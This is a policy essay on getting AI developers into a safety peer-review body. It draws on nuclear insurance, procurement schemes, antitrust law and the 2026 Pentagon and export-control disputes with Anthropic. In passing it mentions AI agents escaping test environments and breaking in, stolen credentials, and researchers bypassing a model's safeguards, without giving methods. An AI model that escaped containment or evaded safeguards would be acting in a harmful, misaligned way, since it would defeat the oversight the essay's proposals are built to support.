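In September, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked for a narrow waiver a few days earlier. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported similar criticism from the administration, after AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

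In August, Ferguson said that competition among model developers was fierce and that the greater danger came from companies that control chips, energy or construction and could use that power to squeeze developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A private condition of access would give some of those companies a new reason to refuse a developer.

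The developers may not need an antitrust exemption just to discuss safety. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he saw no need for one, and that several antitrust experts pointed to an earlier statement by the authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. A July bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow exemption for AI laboratories that share information about threats, but it wouldn't protect companies that jointly refused to serve a holdout, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

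Private plaintiffs can sue whatever the FTC thinks, as the lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development shows.

### What would make a condition of access easier to defend

The surest protection is a law that requires every large provider to check a developer's review status. Providers would then be obeying the law instead of joining a boycott, and none could win the start-up's business by skipping the check.

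An informal request from officials wouldn't protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that government officials had known of their scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. SAFA's founders therefore have little reason to rely on the White House's reported request that they agree on standards among themselves.

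Even a self-regulator set up under federal law can lose its protection from antitrust claims if it acts arbitrarily. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange told its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms, without giving the firms any warning, reasons or hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's power from Congress to regulate its members didn't excuse such an unfair boycott. *Northwest* later limited this rule to bodies that, like the exchange, claim a special exemption from antitrust law. An AI body with legal backing would be claiming such an exemption, so it should give a developer reasons and a hearing before telling providers to refuse it service.

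Open criteria and appeals would also help protect a purely private body, though they wouldn't make it immune. If any developer can apply, the tests are public and an independent panel hears appeals, a rejected start-up will find it harder to show that its competitors rigged the result. Accepting an equivalent review from another organisation would help too, because the start-up would have a second way to get its chips.

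A federal law of 2004 gives some extra protection to standards bodies that are open and balanced and have an appeals process. A court must weigh the benefits of their standards work against the harm, and if they have notified the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of triple damages. But the law doesn't protect the companies that take part in a standards body, so a cloud company that joined a boycott would still face triple damages.

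## Could insurers make membership a condition of cover?

Insurers turn customers away all the time, so an insurer's refusal would look less like a boycott than a cloud company's refusal would. The American nuclear industry already relies on insurance to keep utilities in INPO, since a utility that left would risk losing cover that federal rules require it to carry.

### How the nuclear insurer uses INPO

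Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, so the plant owners who buy its policies also own it. It covers their own losses after an accident, such as damaged equipment, decontamination and lost power sales. Only NEIL sells the insurance that reactor sites must have to pay for making the plant safe and cleaning it up. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, every site must have at least $1.06 billion of this insurance.

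The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in 2011 that NEIL requires a plant's licence holder to be an active INPO member. A company that leaves must tell NEIL promptly and show how it will get equivalent oversight. Under these rules, a utility could leave INPO and stay insured, but the commission thought NEIL's board would soon discuss cancelling the utility's cover. Nobody has tested this, because every licence holder has stayed in INPO.

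NEIL may have changed the rule since 2011. But Camacho reported this April that INPO's practices are still a key reference for insurers deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

NEIL also charges lower premiums to the plants INPO rates highest. It can visit INPO's office at least once a year to read the ratings, but it doesn't get copies.

NEIL also enforces safety standards of its own. One of its policies, for the two-reactor South Texas Project, is public because the plant's finance manager sent it to the NRC (Clark (2015), in *Errata- Nuclear insurance Protection*). The plant paid $4.8 million for a year's cover from April 2014, with a limit of $1.5 billion per accident. NEIL could inspect the plant at any reasonable time. If it found dangerous equipment, it could ask the plant to take the equipment out of service, and suspend the cover on that equipment if the plant refused.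 If the plant breached NEIL's standards, NEIL could raise the premium or the plant's share of any loss. If the plant disagreed, it could put its case to a panel of five employees of other NEIL members, whose opinion wasn't binding.

Members are also liable for one another's losses. If NEIL runs short of money after an accident, it can send them a further bill, which for South Texas could have reached ten times the premium. Constellation, which owns the largest American reactor fleet, could owe about $297 million a year, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies*. NEIL has never sent such a bill since it began in 1973, but it still requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or guarantee payment in some other way.

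### Ninety-five reactors pay for one accident

Claims from the public come under a different system, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current rules. After an accident, the plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 covered reactors then share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $166 million with a possible surcharge. They pay the same share however well they run their plants. Owners owe no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so paying the maximum would take almost seven years.

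Here is what an accident at one reactor would cost a company that owns twenty others:

| Damage to the public | Paid by the plant's own insurance | Levy per reactor | Bill for the owner of 20 other reactors | Left for Congress to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | – | – | – |
| $2 billion | $500 million | $15.8 million | $316 million | – |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | $2 billion | – |
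| $200 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $3.3 billion | About $184 billion |

The first row is what insurers paid for Three Mile Island, including legal costs. The last is roughly the scale of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which the NRC told Congress had caused more than $200 billion in damage. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the limit for a three-reactor accident in the US would be higher, at $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents.

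Even with the limit, a careful utility can lose billions through someone else's carelessness. If neglect at another company's plant adds one in a thousand to the yearly chance of an accident that triggers the full levy, it costs the owner of twenty reactors an average of $3.3 million a year. The owner can't enter a rival's control room on its own, but it can lend engineers to INPO, which has that access.

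But the levy did not create INPO. Congress introduced the levy in 1975, when the maximum was only $5 million per reactor, and the utilities set up no peer-review body until after the accident four years later. The accident never triggered the levy. Fear of the public and the NRC probably did more to create INPO, and insurance then made it hard for utilities to leave.

The levy also leaves out reactors below 100 megawatts. Their owners need at most $74 million of liability insurance, and the federal government pays further claims up to a total of $560 million. Several of the start-ups that haven't committed to INPO plan reactors this small, so they will lack one of the reasons the older utilities have to watch one another.

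### Do AI developers need the cover?

For insurers to do the same in AI, four things have to be true:

- Developers need the insurance.
- Insurers can put a price on the risk.
- The results of a review help to predict losses.
- No other insurer will sell the same cover without a review.

The biggest developers can manage without much insurance. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require it. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money for claims, or creating a "captive", an insurer owned by the business it covers. Anthropic was putting some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied.

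For the hypothetical laboratory with $20 billion in revenue, $300 million is 1.5 per cent of a year's sales. Losing that much cover would be a nuisance, but the laboratory would be unlikely to delay a model launch to keep it. Losing cover would matter more to a start-up, which has less money to pay for losses itself and whose business customers may require it to carry insurance.

Developers also need less liability cover if courts rarely hold them liable. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that a developer is generally liable only if it skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Frontier AI has few such precautions so far, but a review body's written standards could establish more and so increase developers' demand for insurance.

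Insurers may have more influence over developers' customers than over the developers themselves. In January, Miles Brundage, who had just founded a non-profit institute to promote AI audits, suggested that insurers could require audits before covering large companies against interruptions to business that depends on AI (Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). A bank's insurer could ask whether an outside body had reviewed the developer of the bank's main model. If enough insurers asked, a developer that stayed out would lose sales, even if it bought no insurance itself.

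For now, many insurers are trying not to cover the risk at all. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that let insurers exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point.

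An insurer that excludes every AI risk can't reward a developer for accepting a review. But exclusions also leave businesses without cover they may want, and an insurer could offer to restore it for models from reviewed developers. That would give membership a commercial value it doesn't have today.

### Pricing the risk, and what a review would add

Insurers are retreating from AI mainly because they can't see what they would be insuring, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They don't know which models a customer runs or whether its safety controls exist. So they can't tell whether the customers most eager for cover are the riskiest, or whether customers become careless once covered. Peer review could help with both problems if insurers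 could see the results.

A short loss history makes pricing harder but needn't prevent it. Nuclear insurers had almost no loss history in 1957, and the NRC lists other obstacles, including potentially catastrophic losses and very few reactors to spread them across. The insurers pooled their money, and by the end of 2018 they had handled claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid out about $522 million. But at the start, private insurance covered only the first $60 million of an accident, and the government promised another $500 million.

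Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS says that market took about twenty years to mature, and that insurers never found a way to verify customers' security well enough to reduce the risk as well as price it. AI insurers could likewise raise premiums for all developers without inspecting any of them.

Nobody yet knows whether a developer's review results would predict its losses, because no organisation has rated AI developers as INPO rates plants. Severe accidents would be too rare to settle the question. In the earlier example, where five developers each have a yearly risk of 1 per cent and one has a risk of 3 per cent, a severe accident would happen about once every twelve years. Insurers would need to see several before they could say that badly rated developers had more of them.

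An AI body could test its ratings sooner by comparing them with smaller incidents, such as escapes from test environments, stolen credentials and successful attacks on safeguards. INPO can do the same with unplanned shutdowns. SAFA's planned reporting rules could supply the incident records if insurers were allowed to use them. Even then, a developer that prevents small failures may not be good at preventing large ones.

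AIUC-1 is an early attempt to connect insurance with a safety standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote it for AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, and sells insurance linked to it. The standard covers problems such as leaked data, harmful answers and unreliable actions, which might cause losses for a business that uses an agent for customer service. Insurers may collect enough claims for these losses to learn what a certificate is worth. AIUC-1 deals much less with whether a laboratory can contain an unreleased model or protect its weights. The company has a commercial interest in the standard's success, so its claims need checking. It has given money to Brundage's institute, and Brundage says it did so because it sees value in auditing.

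### Would another insurer skip the review?

NEIL's rule works because plant owners can't buy the required cover from anyone else, but AI developers can choose among insurers or insure themselves. Suppose one insurer demands a review that would delay a launch by two weeks, at a cost of $10 million in lost profit. The developer would choose a rival that charged $1 million more but required no review.

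American insurers have more legal room than cloud companies to agree on a common condition. Federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules where the states regulate it, although the exemption doesn't cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court said that insurers aren't boycotting a customer when they jointly insist on certain terms for a policy, but they are when they jointly refuse it unrelated business to make it accept those terms. So insurers might be able to agree to sell AI liability cover only to developers that have been reviewed. Agreeing to deny unreviewed developers fire insurance as well would be much riskier. None of this would affect a developer that chose to go uninsured.

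AI therefore lacks most of the conditions that make NEIL's rule work. The first and last are missing for the largest developers, and nobody has yet shown that reviews predict losses. A law could supply the first by making insurance compulsory.

### The case for compulsory liability insurance

The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), objects that developers would usually choose and pay the people who certify them, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk also has money at stake.

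An auditor that charges $1 million to examine a developer and misses a serious fault keeps the fee, although its reputation may suffer. Suppose an insurer examines the same developer, puts the yearly chance of a $100 million claim at 2 per cent, and charges $3 million a year for cover. If the true chance is 6 per cent, the insurer will lose an average of $3 million a year, so it has a good reason to find the fault before it sells the policy and to make the developer fix it afterwards.

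LawAI points out that car insurers already pay for safety training, monitor how customers drive and fund research on headlights, because fewer crashes mean fewer claims. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI also argues that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who often know best which ones are cheap and effective. LawAI would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, except for harm to people who didn't sign the contract.

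Insurers wouldn't necessarily send developers to a peer-review body. An insurer could do its own inspections, as NEIL does, or accept a body's review to save the expense. It is more likely to accept the review if the review is good and the insurer can read it. Developers might then worry about what else the insurer would do with the results, which is presumably why INPO lets NEIL read its ratings but not take copies.

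An insurer's power to refuse cover matters more than the size of the discount it offers. Say the law required $500 million of cover, and an insurer put the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount at 1 per cent. The premium would have to be at least $5 million. If a good review convinced the insurer that the chance was half that, the developer could save $2.5 million a year. That would pay for the review visit, estimated earlier at $800,000. But the developer in the earlier example needed a penalty of more than $15 million before joining was worthwhile, so a $2.5 million discount wouldn't persuade it to join. If it couldn't legally operate without insurance and no insurer would cover it without a review, it would have to join.

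A $5 million premium would be a quarter of the hypothetical start-up's revenue, but only 0.25 per cent of its development spending. A law could reduce the amount for developers whose models had passed a test for dangerous capabilities.

The argument is strongest for losses within a policy's limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $50 billion. It has no financial reason to demand precautions that would only reduce losses above that limit, yet preventing such large accidents is a main reason for having a review body. LawAI adds that insurers must hold more capital against unpredictable losses, which limits how much cover they can offer.

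### Losses that no policy can cover

Several proposals would raise more money than ordinary insurers have. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put up money in advance and earn high interest, but lose some or all of their investment if a defined disaster happens. The payout depends on how the disaster is defined, and an AI catastrophe is much harder to define than a hurricane of a given strength.

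Trout (2024) proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government insure the worst losses directly. Developers of models above a size threshold would have to take part and pay according to their risk, so the government could charge an unreviewed developer more. That developer also couldn't switch to a less strict insurer. But the government would need to judge the risk well, and Trout accepts that no government could pay for a disaster that ended civilisation. Governments are also the insurer of last resort for nuclear power, as the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* acknowledges.

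Congress could also copy the Price-Anderson levy. Suppose each of six developers had to pay up to $2 billion towards a severe accident at any of them. If the holdout had a 3 per cent chance of such an accident each year, that risk would cost each of the other five an average of $60 million a year, so they would have a strong reason to want the holdout reviewed. The levy would raise at most $12 billion, less than the nuclear one, and a start-up might be unable to pay its share. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) examined a similar worry after limited liability companies, which can shield a parent company's assets, began to take over reactor licences. An AI fund would need guarantees like NEIL's, or money paid in advance.

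Open-weight models are also hard to insure, because an insurer would have little influence over them after release. An insurer that finds a problem at a power station can demand a repair or suspend the cover, which gives the operator a reason to act. Once a developer has published a model's weights, cancelling its policy would not stop other people from running copies. The insurer would have to set one price at publication for everything that strangers might do with the model for years. It could therefore insist on a review before release. Companies that host the model are easier to insure because they control their own service.

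### What shipowners did when their insurers refused them

Shipping has an insurance condition much like NEIL's. Twelve mutual insurers, called protection and indemnity clubs, cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims such as oil spills and injuries. A club normally insures only ships certified by an approved classification society, a body that inspects hulls and machinery. The clubs share their largest claims, so each has a reason to care which ships the others insure.

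The other 10 per cent includes some of the most dangerous ships at sea. In December 2022 the G7 countries and the European Union barred their companies from insuring shipments of Russian crude oil sold above a price cap, at first $60 a barrel. A "shadow fleet" of hundreds of tankers, many of them old, kept carrying the oil with Russian insurers, obscure ones or none that anyone could identify. One such tanker, the *Pablo*, exploded off Malaysia in May 2023 with the loss of three crew members, and it had no known insurer to pay for removing the wreck. Norwegian authorities have since investigated a company, Ro Marine, over fake ship insurance papers.

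Sanctions drove most of these tankers away from the clubs, so their departure doesn't prove that inspections alone would drive shipowners away. It does show that refusing cover achieves little when a customer can buy it elsewhere. India, a major buyer of Russian oil, approved several Russian insurers to cover tankers calling at its ports. The clubs' share of tonnage stayed high, but much of the danger had moved to ships they no longer inspected.

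A Chinese AI developer would find it even easier to stay outside. Port officials can ask for a tanker's insurance certificate and detain the ship if it has none, but model weights can be downloaded across a border without anyone checking the developer's insurance. Moonshot or DeepSeek could buy cover from a Chinese insurer or go without, and an American compulsory-insurance law would reach them only through any business or assets they had in the United States.

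Western insurers could still set conditions for the Western companies that use these models. An American hospital that runs Kimi K3 needs insurance, and its insurer could charge more, or exclude claims involving the model, until an acceptable body had reviewed it. If enough hospitals and banks faced those terms, Moonshot might decide that a review was worth having. The terms wouldn't affect criminals who download the same model, because they don't need insurance.

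## Could governments require membership of their suppliers, or of everyone?

Governments buy AI, and they can attach conditions to their purchases without passing a law. Two American programmes already make an outside assessment a condition of sale, but they cover cybersecurity and don't examine how a developer handles the dangers of its own models.

### How an assessment becomes a condition of sale

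The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers the cloud services that federal agencies use. On its traditional route, a company works out how much harm a breach would do, which determines the security controls it needs. It describes those controls in a plan and pays an accredited assessor to test them. Officials read the assessor's report and decide whether to authorise the service. The company must then keep scanning for weaknesses and be reassessed every year. Other agencies can rely on the same authorisation, so one assessment can give a company access to much of the federal market.

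The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) does something similar for military contractors. They used to vouch for their own security, and the Pentagon found that many weren't doing what they had promised. Under CMMC, firms that handle only routine contract information still assess themselves. Most firms with more sensitive information will need an outside assessment against 110 requirements every three years. Pentagon assessors handle the most sensitive cases. A firm without the right certificate can't win the contract, and its subcontractors may need certificates too. A private non-profit accredits the outside assessors, much as SAFA plans to accredit AI auditors.

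An agency that uses a model through an authorised cloud still learns little about the laboratory that trained it. In August 2025, AI companies were selling to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while waiting for their own FedRAMP accreditation, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Mitch and colleagues at the think tank RAND point out that a developer can sell this way without applying the full set of security controls to the systems where it builds its models.

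### RAND's three designs

Mitch and colleagues would close that gap by extending FedRAMP from cloud services to AI developers. The White House budget office would issue the policy, and a new clause in federal purchasing rules would make it binding on suppliers. A FedRAMP office for AI would set a developer's security requirements based on what agencies used its model for. Helping with personnel records would require less protection than analysing top-secret intelligence. An accredited assessor would test the developer's security. The authorisation might last two years, with a reassessment after any major change to the model, and the office could suspend or revoke it.

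They compare this scheme with a law covering every high-risk developer and with certification by an industry consortium:

| | Law for high-risk developers | Authorisation for federal suppliers | Industry certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Every developer above a compute threshold | Developers whose models agencies use | Developers that choose to join |
| Who checks? | Government inspectors | An accredited assessor | An outside auditor, then a committee of the consortium |
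| What can failure cost? | Fines, or a halt to training | Federal business | The certificate, and bad publicity |
| Security achieved | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Likely compliance | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Burden on industry | Heavy | Medium | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, drawn from interviews and case studies of seven security programmes in other industries. They seem reasonable, but nobody has tried any of the three schemes on AI developers. Under the scheme in the middle column, a developer that finds the requirements too strict can give up its federal customers, so the government has to keep the requirements mild enough for the suppliers it wants.

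All three schemes mainly address theft and tampering. A laboratory could guard its weights perfectly and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. To bring developers into a peer-review body, an agency would have to ask for a much broader review than the one RAND describes.

The government could also combine two of the schemes by accepting the consortium's certificate as evidence for federal authorisation. This would give the consortium a penalty it can't create itself. Mitch and colleagues found that even industry-led regimes, such as the one for the electricity grid, depend on powers that come from government.

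### What federal buyers ask for now

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, introduced a clause for buying large language models on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must generally keep government data on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised services, and report security incidents within 72 hours. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can also run its own automated tests of a model, including safety tests, and suspend its use at any time.

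None of these terms requires an outside body to examine a developer's safety practices. The closest is a duty to check subcontractors that handle government data. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor can rely on a subcontractor's own statements, or on existing audits and certificates, for this check. A review body's certificate might count one day, but the check concerns how a firm looks after data, and a firm can pass it without outside review.

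Two White House memoranda of April 2025 also set terms for how federal agencies use and buy AI, and they require testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continuous monitoring for "high impact" uses, according to Holland & Knight's *Trump Administration Issues AI Memoranda And Executive Order With Government Contracts Impacts* (2025). Such testing might show that a model makes mistakes with disability claims, but not whether its developer can contain its next model during training.

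### What the government's custom is worth

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. Even if the Pentagon spent the whole amount in one year, it would equal only 1 per cent of the invented laboratory's $20 billion in annual revenue.

The military could afford to spend more. A research director at the data company PitchBook put American defence spending on autonomous systems and AI at $13.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. If a tenth of that went on AI models and five developers shared it equally, each would get $270 million, still under 1.5 per cent of the invented laboratory's revenue.

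A small share of revenue can still change a decision. The developer in the earlier example would join a review body if staying out cost it more than $15 million a year in profit. If the laboratory faced the same costs and made 10 per cent profit on government work, the result would depend on how much it sold and on how far the condition extended:

| Sales that depend on a review | Amount a year | Share of revenue | Profit at stake | Enough to make it join? |
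|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | No |
| Half a Pentagon contract | $100 million | 0.5% | $10 million | No |
| A full Pentagon contract | $200 million | 1% | $20 million | Yes |
| The same, plus models that contractors use in federal work | $2.2 billion | 11% | $220 million | Yes, easily |

The last row assumes that the laboratory sells $2 billion of services a year to companies that use its models for federal work. That figure is a guess, but the real amounts may be large. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic warned the Pentagon's blacklisting, which extended to military contractors, could cost it billions in lost business and reputational damage.

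GSA has moved away from that stronger pressure. The first draft of its clause, in March 2026, also covered AI that contractors used internally for their government work. The final version generally excludes such use, so a contractor can write its reports for an agency with a model from an unreviewed developer.

A purchasing condition has no effect on a developer that doesn't want government customers. A start-up that sells a companion chatbot to teenagers has no federal contract to lose, and neither does a developer that releases its model weights for free.

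### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to try to make Anthropic drop safety restrictions on its model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

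The Pentagon issued its designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and issued a final ruling against it on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond.

Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The Pentagon had argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law didn't require hostile intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic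 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Anthropic isn't barred from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. As of early December, there is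 no public report of a decision.

The Pentagon had a real operational concern, since commanders need to know that a tool will work. But a review body could easily run into the same conflict. If SAFA required members to build certain refusals into every version of their models, a member that complied would raise the same concern, and the Pentagon might lawfully exclude it under the appeals court's reasoning. One agency could then require membership while another penalised a developer for following the body's rules.

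GSA came close to writing the Pentagon's demand into ordinary contracts. Its March draft would have barred models from refusing requests because of their developers' "discretionary policies", according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026). Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk mentions such a ban in the final version.

The Pentagon also kept trying to buy from the company it was threatening. Days before the designation, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. The government also continued to discuss using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence.

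A developer that knows an agency badly wants its model may ignore a threat to stop buying it, or expect a waiver. An agency with several good suppliers could refuse to buy for longer. It would also have a stronger legal position if its published terms required the review of every bidder. Lin described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor, but objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice.

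### The Fable 5 order

On 12 June 2026 the government took a much stronger measure against the same company, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

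The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* adds that CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to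 "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic made these changes in under three weeks, while the dispute over the Pentagon's terms has lasted most of the year. A developer evidently acts faster when it risks losing all its customers rather than just one. If the government could lawfully stop any unreviewed developer from selling, it would hardly need contracts or insurance to get developers to join.

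But the June order is a poor template for a membership rule. The government published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, so other developers couldn't tell how to avoid the same treatment. The report came from Amazon, which builds competing models but also owns part of Anthropic. Export controls apply to foreigners' access, so they would be an odd way to deal with a model sold only to Americans. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

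Eastland and Cook reported in July that officials were considering an independent AI regulator under the SEC, partly because companies objected to such improvised interventions. This was an early form of the plan that later stalled. They also reported that Elon Musk had praised Hassabis's similar proposal, two months before he was said to be lobbying against the government's version.

### Protection from lawsuits

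A government could also reward developers for joining. Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models, so a fraud victim, for example, couldn't sue the developer whose model the fraudster had used. The bodies could compete on price and methods, with rules to stop them from competing by being lenient with developers.

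The protection is worth more to developers that face more lawsuits. If a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $1 billion case over misuse, protection saves it an average of $10 million a year, which isn't enough to bring in the developer that needed more than $15 million. A 2 per cent chance would raise the saving to $20 million and bring that developer in. The most dangerous developers therefore have the most to gain, so the scheme depends on the certifying body being willing to turn them away.

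If that body made a mistake, an injured person would bear the loss. A criminal who used the model may be impossible to find or have no money, which is often why a victim would sue the developer. The protection would also reduce developers' need for insurance, and with it any pressure from insurers. But Ball's scheme leaves developers liable for harm that no user intended, such as a break-in by an agent that escaped from a test.

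California considered a version of this idea in 2025. Its bill, SB 813, would have had the state license private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury cases. The bill stalled in the state Senate's appropriations committee that May. There is no public report that a later version became law, and the two-year legislative session has ended, so supporters would probably have to introduce a new bill.

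### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo review by licensed verifiers, without requiring them to join an organization. King explains that a verifier would see all of a company's operations and records. It would send its assessment to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back or soften a bad result. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would give future orders like the one in June a clearer legal basis.

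King expects verifiers to compete on quality, since the department could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Developers might still pick lenient verifiers, as LawAI fears. To reduce that risk, the department could choose the verifier itself or have CAISI repeat a few assessments each year.

The bill has gone to two House committees, and there is no public report of a vote. Even if it passed, it wouldn't create a peer-review body. A verifier might hire engineers who have worked at the laboratories, but developers would have no duty to lend staff to review their rivals or to share what they learned.

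### Could Congress make everyone join?

Congress already requires brokers to join FINRA, a private body, so compulsory membership is possible in principle. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, examines a similar body for AI in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He takes the case for relying on private experts seriously, but warns that this kind of self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may underestimate.

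One barrier is the legal limit on giving government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected to giving some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. A law that made every AI developer obey thresholds set by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would invite the same objection.

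Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a revised scheme that gave the government the final decision. Producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

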